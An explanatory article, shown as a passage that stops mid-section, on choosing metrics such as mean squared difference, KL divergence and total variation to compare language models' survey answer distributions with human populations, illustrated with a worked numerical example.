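# Choosing metrics to compare the value distributions of language models and people

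## How survey answers become distributions that can be compared

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). When given a social survey question and its answer options, a model will usually output one of the options. Since about 2023, researchers have asked models hundreds of survey questions and compared the results with the answers of real populations. Some want to know which country or party a model's output resembles, while others hope to replace part of a human sample with simulated respondents.

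A metric here means any formula that scores the agreement or distance between two sets of answers. Both sets must be in the same form before they can be compared. In most of this literature, that form is an answer distribution, which is the share of answers that falls on each option of one question.

### The human side

Much of the human data comes from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in waves since 1981. Interviewers ask national samples about religion, migration, trust and politics, and record each answer as a whole number, often from 1 to 10. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, reports that the survey covers 55 countries and 80 languages. The national samples in that study ranged from 1,200 people in Czechia to 3,036 in China.

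Two other collections repackage existing polls for use with models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, which has 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with answers broken down for 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, which has answers by country to 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

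Going from respondents to shares is mostly counting. Santurkar and colleagues write the human distribution on question $q$ as

$$D_H(q) = \sum_h w_h F(h,q)$$

where $F(h,q)$ marks the option that respondent $h$ chose and the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. With equal weights this is a plain head count. Pollsters also supply unequal weights, which correct for groups that took part too rarely. Say a sample of ten has only two young people, and the pollster gives each of them a weight of 0.2 and each of the other eight 0.075. If the two young people alone choose option 5, its share is 0.40 with weights and 0.20 without. Durmus and colleagues divided raw counts within each country, while Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used Pew's weights. So the "human answer" is already partly a matter of method.

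Answer options may or may not have an order. One World Values Survey item is about whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, and its five substantive options run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A Pew item on sex between unmarried adults offers "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation", which have no obvious order. Averaging the answers therefore makes sense for the jobs item but very little for the Pew item.

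Santurkar and colleagues number the options from 1 upward, compare refusals separately, and give a final hedging option such as "Neither" the mean of the other numbers. This works well for scales, but Merzlyakova and colleagues judge only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA to be properly ordered, so any metric that uses the numbers imposes an order on many questions whose options don't properly have one.

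### Getting a distribution out of a model

A model has no respondents to count, so researchers have to construct its distribution, and several recipes are in use.

The early studies mostly read off the probabilities of the option letters. The model assigns each letter a log probability $\ell_i$ as the next token, and the researcher exponentiates these and divides by their sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

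One pass through the model yields the whole distribution, with no sampling noise. That distribution tends to be very lopsided. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, typically put a probability of more than 0.99 on a single option. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35% when the alternative was a good democracy, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy.

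For some models, an answer letter with a space before it is a separate token from the letter alone, and it carries most of the probability. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading one token instead of the other can change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

Repeated sampling is more like a poll. The researcher asks the model the same question $N$ times, and the software draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Each option's share is $n_i/N$, where $n_i$ is the number of times the model gave option $i$. Before each draw, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore favours tokens that were already likely.

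Shen and colleagues note that when a model is sampled five times at temperature 0.7, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing. This figure is consistent with a question that has two options, because the temperature lowers the option's probability from 0.10 to about 0.042, and $0.958^5 \approx 0.81$. At temperature 1, the option would still have a 59% chance of never appearing.

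Other studies take one greedy answer, meaning that the software always picks the most probable next token. The resulting "distribution" has 100% on one option and no spread at all, whatever the model's probabilities were. If the answer is a single token, a model that leans 51 to 49 and a model that leans 99 to 1 give the same greedy output. (The choice between greedy decoding and sampling also moves the scores considerably.)

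Researchers can also prompt the model to state a percentage for each option instead of simulating answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this verbalized distribution with letter probabilities and with a string of 30 answers that the model generates at once. They first tested a biased coin, giving the probability of heads in the prompt. The letter probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the given values, while the stated percentages and the 30-flip strings were much closer.

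On survey questions, the researchers scored each method of extracting a model's answer distribution by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in option shares (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap). GPT-4 scored 0.550 when the distribution came from its letter probabilities and 0.229 when it came from the percentages it stated. Equal shares for every option would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than an uninformed guess by the first method and clearly better by the second.

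The models in that comparison are now old, but newer models show the same gap. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish emulation, where a model's single answers add up to a distribution, from estimation, where the model states the distribution outright. They tested three pairs of models, each consisting of a base model (trained only to continue text) and its post-trained version (trained further to act as an assistant). The base model was better at emulation in every pair. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo pair, the total variation distance (lower is better) was 0.274 for the base model and 0.427 for the post-trained one. In estimation, the post-trained model did better, at 0.185 compared with 0.223 for the base model. A stated distribution is a forecast about people, so even an accurate one is weak evidence of how varied the model's own answers would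 be.

### Personas, and why runs are not respondents

Researchers can also vary the prompt. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) includes a method that collects one answer to each of five paraphrases of a question, so that the spread comes from wording. Personas, which are prompts that assign the model demographic traits, are far more common. Santurkar and colleagues tried three forms: an earlier survey answer that reveals a trait such as party affiliation, a short free-text biography, and a plain instruction to pretend to be a Democrat.

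Personas in the prompt change a model's answers, sometimes too much. On the question about sex between unmarried adults, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested assigned a probability of 0.8% to "morally unacceptable" by default and 73.9% when the prompt specified someone from Russia. About 31% of Russian respondents chose that answer.

A model's answers vary across personas because the profiles differ, and across runs of one prompt because the software draws random numbers. Neither kind of variation is obviously the same as disagreement among people. Suppose a poll of 100 people yields fifty 1s and fifty 5s, and 100 runs of a model do too. If the people were asked again next month, mostly the same fifty would choose 1, and they would probably differ from the other fifty on related questions. The model's runs are separate random draws, so there is no lasting group of fifty to ask again.

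Human answers contain noise too. Survey methodologists have long modelled a reply as a stable part plus error, so the human distribution reflects error as well as disagreement. But the proportions seem to be very different for people and models. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded traits of one respondent in the European Social Survey. They compared the model's answers to 15 attitude questions under each persona with that respondent's own answers.

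The traits in the profile explained 19.2% of the variance in the human answers. The other 80.8% came from everything the profile omits, including noise. When GPT-5-mini was run three times on each of 1,000 personas, the variance between runs was 9.8% of the human variance, or about 12% of the variance the profile did not explain. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulated finance chiefs' forecasts, with three calls for each of 6,075 survey responses. Roughly 96% of the variance was between responses, and hardly any was between calls.

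Raising the temperature would add variation, but that variation would not reflect differences between actual people. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled their post-trained models at temperature 1.5 and still got far more repetitive text than from the base models.

Libovický treats each chat session as comparable to one respondent, arguing that a language model resembles a collection of many possible speakers and that a session draws one of them. This assumption is partly testable because the model answers all 143 adapted questions in a single conversation. If sessions are like respondents, the answers within a session should be related to each other in the same way as one person's answers.

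### Three targets

The average answer is the simplest target. If option $k$ has share $p_k$, the average is $\sum_k k\,p_k$, one number per question.

Unlike an average, the answer distribution on a single question shows the share of every option, and therefore the spread of answers, which is usually measured by the standard deviation. A model can match human averages well but still get the distribution wrong. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. The models reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. For the quantity people bought, however, no model got closer to the human distribution than a baseline that ignores the conditions and repeats the pooled human shares.

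The joint distribution describes how answers to several questions occur together in the same respondent. Suppose a survey asks two yes/no questions, whether religion should play a larger role in society and whether mothers of young children should stay at home, and half the respondents say yes to each. The same half might say yes both times, or the two answers might be unrelated, so that a quarter of respondents falls into each of the four combinations. These two societies are very different, but each question has the same average and the same distribution in both.

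A model that matches people on one target does not necessarily match them on the next. In Suchecki and Florès's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 87% of the human variance and GPT-5-mini kept 62%, so Gemini came closer to the human spread. But Gemini's answers to the 15 questions varied along about 5.0 independent patterns and GPT-5-mini's along 5.3, compared with 9.7 for the human answers.

The joint distribution also requires each respondent's full set of answers, which published percentages don't provide. Researchers usually collect a model's letter probabilities and stated percentages one question at a time, so these cannot supply the joint distribution either.

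### What past studies compared

Libovický lists 25 studies that gave standardized surveys to language models, with the way each obtained its answers and the metric it used against human data. The tally is scattered:

| Comparison with human data | What it looks at | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | whether the model's answer matches one reference answer | 5 |
| Mean squared difference | squared gap between averages | 3 |
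| Wasserstein distance | how far answers must move along the scale | 2 |
| L1 distance | absolute differences | 2 |
| KL divergence | log ratios of option shares | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | a symmetric relative of KL divergence | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | whether two sets of scores rise and fall together | 1 |
| Fixation index | distance between populations, a borrowing from genetics | 1 |
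| None listed | | 9 |

Five of the nine studies in the last row used questionnaires with their own scoring key, such as the Political Compass. Studies that share a survey do not agree on a metric any more than the others do. Nine of the 25 studies drew on the World Values Survey. One of these had no listed metric, and between them the other eight used accuracy, mean squared difference, Pearson correlation and the fixation index.

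Ten studies took only one answer per question, either by greedy decoding or from a single random draw, so they could not seriously examine the model's distribution. As far as Libovický knows, no earlier work considered how answers to different questions correlate.

### A running example

An example with made-up numbers will show how the metrics differ. It uses a five-point question like the one on jobs and immigrants, where 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly". H is the human distribution, and A and B are the distributions of two models.

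| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (humans) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.64 |
| A (model) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| B (model) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 1.46 |

The humans are split, with 60% at the two ends of the scale. The variance of their answers, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is $2 \times (0.30 \times 2^2 + 0.15 \times 1^2) = 2.70$. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.64.

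Model A matches the human mean exactly, but it puts 80% of its answers on the midpoint, the option the fewest people chose. Its variance is 0.32, about 12% of the human variance. Researchers call this variance collapse, meaning that a model's answers vary much less than human answers to the same question. Model B keeps about 79% of the human variance and has large shares of its answers at both ends of the scale, but it leans toward disagreement, and its mean differs from the human mean by 0.6 of a scale step. Model A is therefore closer to the humans in mean, while Model B is closer in variance.

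## Metrics that compare average answers

The simplest way to score a model against a population is to compare their average answers to each question. In the running example, this favours Model A over Model B. How sensible that is depends on what the score is for and on a detail of the calculation that is easy to leave vague.

### Mean squared difference

Survey questions have scales of different lengths, so the calculation of mean squared difference (MSD) starts by putting every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question with options 1 to $K$, option $k$ becomes $(k-1)/(K-1)$. The five options of the jobs question become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The researcher then averages the rescaled answers to each question $q$, once for the humans ($h_q$) and once for the model ($m_q$), squares the gap between the two averages, and takes the mean of these squares over all $Q$ questions:

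$$\text{MSD} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}(m_q - h_q)^2$$

The human average and Model A's average are both 3.0, which becomes 0.5. Model B's average of 3.6 becomes 0.65. On this question, A scores 0 and B scores $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The square root of B's score is easier to interpret, because it means that B's average differs from the human average by 0.15 of the length of the scale.

Averaging the answers to a question discards their spread. Squaring removes the direction of the gap, so the total doesn't show whether the model leans toward agreement or disagreement. The mean over questions hides where the gaps are. (A correlation between the two sets of averages has a different blind spot, since it ignores a gap that is the same on every question.)

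Rescaling discards less information, but it changes the weights. One step is a third of the range of a four-point scale and a ninth of the range of a ten-point scale, so after squaring, a one-step gap counts nine times as much on the four-point question as on the ten-point question.

Some studies use the absolute gap $|m_q - h_q|$ instead of the squared gap and call the metric L1 or Manhattan distance. The choice matters when the gaps are uneven. If one model is off by 0.15 on each of two questions and another is off by 0.05 and 0.25, both have a mean absolute gap of 0.15, but their MSDs are 0.0225 and 0.0325. Squaring makes sense if one large error is worse than several small ones. Like MSD, L1 between averages ignores the spread of answers. It also differs from the L1 distance between option shares, which is twice the total variation distance.

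### Two calculations that share a name

When a researcher has sampled $N$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to a question, there are two ways to compute something that fits the name "mean squared difference". One is the formula above, which can be called average-to-average MSD. The other compares every single model answer with the human average and then takes the mean of the squares. Call it answer-to-average MSD:

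$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - h)^2$$

To see how the two are related, split each gap into two parts, $x_i - h = (x_i - m) + (m - h)$, where $m$ is the model's average. Squaring gives

$$(x_i - h)^2 = (x_i - m)^2 + 2(x_i - m)(m - h) + (m - h)^2$$

The middle term vanishes in the mean over all $N$ answers, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - h)^2 = s^2 + (m - h)^2$$

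where $s^2$ is the variance of the model's own answers. So the answer-to-average score is the average-to-average score plus the model's variance. The human variance appears nowhere. If two models have the same average, the one that varies less gets the better score, however divided the humans are.

In the running example, variances on the 0–1 scale are one sixteenth of those on the 1–5 scale, because the 0–1 scale is a quarter as long.

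| Model | Average-to-average MSD | Model's variance | Answer-to-average MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.0225 | 0.134 | 0.156 |
| Exact copy of the human distribution | 0 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Always answers 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

An exact copy of the human distribution has the worst answer-to-average score in the table. A model that always answers 4 scores much better, although its average is wrong and its answers have no spread. About 86% of Model B's score is variance, even though B's variance is lower than the humans'. Average-to-average MSD doesn't penalise the copy, but it gives the same score to Model A and to a model that always answers 3.

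Model A comes out ahead of Model B by either formula, despite its variance collapse.

The answer-to-average version is reasonable for judging single replies. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only one, and the formula gives the expected squared gap between that reply and the population's average. But it is a poor measure of similarity between two sets of answers, because a perfect match doesn't get the best score.

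If a study takes only one answer per question, $x_1$ and $m$ are the same number and the two formulas agree. The choice of formula matters when researchers sample repeatedly, and it matters a lot when they compare greedy decoding with sampling, because the answer-to-average formula adds a penalty only to the sampled answers.

Libovický makes exactly that comparison. The paper describes squared differences between "the scores sampled from the model" and the human averages, which suggests the answer-to-average formula, but the MSD figures it reports between pairs of countries fit only the average-to-average formula. Those figures are the same in both directions, whereas the answer-to-average formula would add the variance of whichever country came first. They are also too small to include that variance. The figure for the United States and the United Kingdom is 0.009. If it included the variance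 of American answers, the typical standard deviation among Americans would be less than one step on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe of a national sample answering questions about religion and politics.

So either the description is imprecise and every score compares averages, or the model scores contain a variance term that the country scores lack. In the second case, it would be misleading to say that a model is about as far from Americans as another country is, because the model's own variance would inflate its score. The released code should show which is true, and anyone comparing new scores with the published ones should check it first.

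### Distance on a cultural map

Libovický lists *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) under MSD in a summary of earlier work, but Tao, Viberg and colleagues computed a distance on the Inglehart–Welzel Cultural Map. Political scientists built this map from ten survey questions on topics including happiness, trust, the importance of God, abortion and national pride. The map places each country on two axes, one running from survival values to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values.

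To rebuild the map, Tao and colleagues took 393,536 responses from 112 countries and standardized the answers so that each question had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the answers that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. They kept two of these sums, rescaled them to match the published map, and averaged the respondents' scores to get one point per country. Five countries lacked data on at least one question, which left 107.

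For the models, they put the same ten questions to five versions of GPT at temperature 0, with an instruction to answer as "an average human being" or one of nine similar phrases. (GPT-3 got only one of the ten phrases.) The model's point is the mean over the phrases. If the model is at $(x_m, y_m)$ and the country at $(x_c, y_c)$, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

This distance is closely related to average-to-average MSD. If the ten standardized questions were the coordinates, the squared distance would be exactly ten times the MSD of the standardized answers. The map differs because it reduces the questions to two axes. These two components explain 39% of the variation in the human answers, and a gap between model and country that lies outside them doesn't count. Gaps can also cancel on the map. If two questions have similar weights and a model's answer is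 too high on one and too low on the other, the model stays in about the same place, while both gaps would add to the MSD.

The results are now dated, since the newest model tested was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its point on the map was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from a country was 2.42. When the prompt specified someone born and living in the country, the average fell to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same map and distance to open-weight models, so the method is still in use.

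A model's position on the map can shift with the tone of the instruction. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with twelve models and 88 countries, keeping the ten questions fixed and changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to those between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten phrases, all in one neutral tone, so their average could not have revealed such a shift. The size of a unit may differ slightly between the two studies, because Nguyen and Ahmad computed the components from country averages and Tao and colleagues computed them from individual responses.

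Nguyen and Ahmad also compared noise with signal on each question. They defined noise as the standard deviation of a model's answers across random seeds plus the standard deviation across 30 prompts, and signal as the standard deviation across models of their average answers. Noise was larger than signal in 49 of 117 model–question pairs. Adding the two standard deviations is deliberately harsh, and the signal is calculated from at most twelve models, so pairs near the threshold could fall on either side of it. The broad finding still held, since every model with a position on the map fell on the self-expression side. Exact distances to particular countries look much less reliable.

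Two of the twelve models had no position on the map because a point needs all ten answers. Llama3.1-8B, for instance, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt. An MSD score could leave out the refused questions, but it would then cover fewer topics, and probably less sensitive ones.

### Agreement after answers become agree or disagree

A metric can also keep only which side of the scale each average falls on. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked people and five models how far AI assistants should align with each of 56 values, such as "Equality" and "National Security", on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They asked this for 28 contexts, each combining one of seven countries with one of four settings, such as healthcare. There were 112 human participants, an average of four per context. The researchers averaged the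 ratings, turned each average into "agree" or "disagree", and compared the model's list with the human one.

The plain agreement rate is the share of values on which both fall on the same side. It flatters a model when nearly everything gets the same answer, and the ValueCompass study therefore used the F1 score. If people and model both reject $b$ values, only the model rejects $u$, and only the people reject $v$, the F1 score for rejection is

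$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + u + v}$$

Suppose people reject 6 of the 56 values and a model accepts them all. The agreement rate is 50 out of 56, or 89%, but the F1 score is 0 for rejection and 0.94 for acceptance. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answer it was computed for. The best model in the ValueCompass study had an F1 score of 0.529. The study coded "disagree" as 1, and software conventionally computes F1 for the answer coded as 1.

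Reducing an average to a side discards its distance from the midpoint, so averages of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement, while averages of 0.51 and 1.00 count as a match. In the running example, the human average is exactly at the midpoint, so moving 1% of people from "agree strongly" to the next option would put the whole population on the "disagree" side, together with Model B. Shen and colleagues call this loss of information the measure's main drawback, and they also report the L1 distance between averages. The binary version does make it easy to see which values people and models disagree on. For example, people often endorsed "National Security", and the models mostly rejected it.

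*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) uses the same two measures without any human answers, to compare the values a model states with the actions it selects. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score of 0.564 in that paper measures the model's consistency with itself, so it isn't comparable to the 0.529 from ValueCompass, which measures similarity to people.

### When the average is the right target

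Comparing averages is enough when a researcher only wants to forecast a country's mean level of trust or the difference in means between two experimental groups. Average-to-average MSD also loses no information about the distribution of answers to a single yes/no question, because the average is the share who say yes, and that share determines the whole distribution.

An average also makes sense when one answer has to serve everybody, because the human average is the single number with the smallest mean squared gap to the individual human answers. (This follows from the derivation above with the roles swapped. For a fixed answer $c$, the mean squared gap is the human variance plus $(c - h)^2$, which is smallest at $c = h$.) For the divided population in the example, that number is the midpoint, which is the best compromise under this criterion but still describes the people poorly, with a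 mean squared gap of 0.169.

Except on two-option questions, all of these metrics also assume that the options are equally spaced, which their order doesn't guarantee. Suppose respondents read the middle option of the jobs question as mild agreement, so that it belongs a quarter of the way along the scale, and the five options sit at 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. The human average becomes 0.4375, Model A's 0.28 and Model B's 0.575. Average-to-average MSD is now 0.025 for A and 0.019 for B, which puts B ahead, although no answers have changed. A ranking of models that depends on averages is worth recomputing with one or two other plausible spacings.

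## KL divergence and other metrics that compare option by option

To compute an average, a researcher must assign a number to every answer option, and the ranking of Model A and Model B depended on those numbers. Comparing the share of answers each option received avoids this step. It also accounts for the spread of answers, because two distributions with the same share for every option have the same variance.

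$p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$, and $q_k$ is the model's share. The metrics in this family all combine these pairs of shares, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to an option that either people or the model rarely choose.

### The log ratio behind KL divergence

Suppose a researcher picks a random respondent, who chose option $k$. That answer had probability $p_k$ under the human distribution and $q_k$ under the model's, so the ratio $p_k/q_k$ measures how strongly the answer supports the human distribution over the model's as its source. In the running example, an answer of 1 is 15 times as probable under the human distribution as under Model A's (0.30 against 0.02), while an answer of 3 is eight times as probable under Model A's distribution as under the human one.

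Taking logarithms turns ratios that multiply into numbers that add, so the evidence from several respondents can be summed. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of this log ratio over respondents:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For Model A the sum is

$$2 \times 0.30\ln 15 + 2 \times 0.15\ln 1.875 + 0.10\ln 0.125 \approx 1.61$$

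and for Model B it is about 0.10. Since $e^{1.61} \approx 5$, each additional respondent multiplies the odds against Model A by a typical factor of 5. Ten respondents would give odds of about 9 million to 1, if the odds were even at the start. For Model B, ten respondents would give odds of less than 3 to 1. The score is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although single terms can be negative, as the one for option 3 is here.

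There is another route to the same formula, through forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster states a probability for each outcome and then pays a penalty of $-\ln q_k$ when outcome $k$ occurs. If the outcomes are the answers of the surveyed people, the average penalty is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k + \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

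The first term on the right is the entropy of the human answers, which measures how divided people are and does not depend on the model. KL divergence is therefore the extra penalty a forecaster incurs by using the model's distribution instead of the true one. In the example, the human entropy is 1.52 nats, so the cross-entropy is 3.13 for Model A, 1.62 for Model B and 1.52 for an exact copy of the human distribution.

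### Human-first and model-first

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The human-first version above averages over people's answers, so it is high when many people choose an option that the model gives little probability. The model-first version, $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, averages over the model's answers, so it is high when the model often gives answers that people rarely give.

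For Model A, the two directions give similar totals, 1.61 and 1.45, for opposite reasons. In the human-first sum, the two ends of the scale contribute 1.62 because Model A almost never goes there. In the model-first sum, the midpoint contributes 1.66 because Model A almost always goes there. (Model B scores 0.10 and 0.09.)

The two directions of KL give very different values when a model never chooses an option that some people choose. If a model never answers 5 but keeps the other four options in the human proportions, its human-first KL is infinite, while its model-first KL is $-\ln 0.70$, or about 0.36, which is low given that 30% of people answer 5.

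Studies of disagreement among people mostly use the human-first direction. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) define KL this way in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, as does Kohli (2026) in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes KL its primary measure because KL picks out models that assign negligible probability to minority answers that a significant share of people choose. This reason also fits the human-first direction. The model-first direction is useful when the worry is that a simulated sample contains opinions hardly anyone holds.

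### Zeros and smoothing

A model that always answers 3 has a model-first KL of $\ln(1/0.10)$, or 2.30 nats. Its human-first KL is infinite, because the calculation divides by zero for each of the other four options. One such question makes the average over a whole survey infinite, however closely the model matches people on the other questions.

Zeros like this are common. Greedy decoding produces them on every question, and repeated sampling produces them whenever no sample contains a given option. The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters are never exactly zero, but they can be very small.

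The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant $c$ to each of the $K$ shares and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$q_k' = \frac{q_k + c}{1 + Kc}$$

This makes the score finite. Unfortunately it also makes the score depend on $c$. For the model that always answers 3, human-first KL comes out as follows:

| Constant $c$ | Human-first KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 4.70 |
| 0.000001 | 10.91 |
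| 0.0000000001 | 19.20 |

The score never converges, because each further factor of ten adds about $0.9 \times \ln 10 \approx 2.07$, where 0.9 is the share of people who chose an option that the model never gives.

The choice of constant can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model scores about 0.10 on each of 100 questions, and another scores 0.05 on 99 of them but always answers 3 on the last. With $c = 0.01$, the second model averages 0.08 and ranks above the first. With the smallest constant in the table, it averages 0.24 and ranks below the first, and the last question accounts for about four fifths of its score.

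Adding 1 to each count of answers makes the constant depend on the number of runs, although it looks more principled. A model that answers 3 in all of 10 runs scores 0.95, and one that answers 3 in all of 100 runs scores 2.67. A KL score from sampled answers means little unless the paper states the smoothing rule, the constant and the number of runs. Recomputing the ranking with a constant a hundred times larger or smaller also helps, because it shows whether the order depends on the constant.

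Smoothing moves a model toward equal shares for every option, which score surprisingly well. On the divided question in the example, putting 20% on each option gives a human-first KL of 0.09, slightly better than Model B's.

A model can lower its KL divergence by hedging on every question, without getting better at identifying which questions divide people. Kohli's experiment used examples on which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the majority answer alone gave a KL of 0.226. Spreading 20% of the training target's weight equally across all the options, for clear and disputed examples alike, lowered KL to 0.175. The correlation between the model's entropy and the human entropy, which measures whether the model is more uncertain where people disagree more, stayed at about 0.48. Training on the actual human shares lowered KL to 0.136 and raised the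 correlation to 0.64.

### Total variation

Total variation distance, the score that Meister and colleagues used, avoids logarithms altogether:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Total variation distance is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. The distance is 70% for Model A and 20% for Model B. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the score, and the score is still defined when an option has zero probability. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, note that Baan and colleagues recommended the metric in 2022 for scoring models against divided human judgments.

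*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) states that this kind of evaluation has no definitive standard and reports several metrics, including total variation and the L1 (Manhattan) distance between option shares. The L1 distance is always twice the total variation, so it adds no information.

One minus total variation is the overlap, $\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) calls it soft accuracy because it is the proportion of the human distribution that the model gets right. This is 30% for Model A and 80% for Model B. The paper compared six metrics and found that a metric from this soft family correlated best with people's preferences, though it describes the correlation as modest.

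### Jensen–Shannon distance, Hellinger distance and chi-square

Jensen–Shannon divergence keeps the logarithms but compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Each share in $M$ is at least half the corresponding share in $P$ and in $Q$, so the ratios of $P$ and $Q$ to $M$ can't exceed 2 and the divergence is always finite. Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, with natural logarithms, so the same pair of distributions looks closer when natural logarithms are used.

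The square root of this divergence is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Nie and colleagues made it their primary measure because it is symmetric, bounded and a metric in the mathematical sense, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0.67 for Model A and 0.18 for Model B.

JSD can mean either the divergence or the distance. Kurniawan and colleagues use it for the divergence, while Nie and colleagues and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) use it for the distance. Model B's divergence is 0.03, so a reader who confuses the two could badly misjudge the model's fit.

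Hellinger distance replaces the logarithms with square roots:

$$\text{Hel}(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}}$$

It is also symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. Model A scores 0.59 and Model B 0.15.

Chi-square divergence squares each gap and divides it by one of the two shares. With the human share underneath, it is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(q_k - p_k)^2}{p_k}$$

Like KL, it has two directions and no upper limit. Dividing by the human share makes it very sensitive to answers that people rarely give, and dividing by the model's share makes it infinite when the model never gives an answer that people choose.

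| Metric | A | B | Always 3 | Equal shares | Range | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first KL (nats) | 1.61 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.09 | 0 to infinity | no |
| Model-first KL (nats) | 1.45 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0 to infinity | no |
| Total variation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| Hellinger distance | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0 to 1 | yes |
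| Chi-square, human share underneath | 5.49 | 0.17 | 9.00 | 0.20 | 0 to infinity | no |
| Chi-square, model share underneath | 8.58 | 0.23 | infinite | 0.18 | 0 to infinity | no |

Model B scores far better than Model A in all seven rows, whereas A scored better on mean squared difference. In all seven rows, B also does about as well as giving every option an equal share. That comparison is easy to compute, and without it a total variation of 0.20 looks better than it is.

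### How much a rare option counts

We can compare the metrics on rare options using two questions with two options each. On the first, 2% of people choose the rarer option and the model gives it 0.01%. On the second, people split evenly and the model gives one option 48.01%. The gap is 1.99 percentage points on both questions, so total variation is 0.0199 for each.

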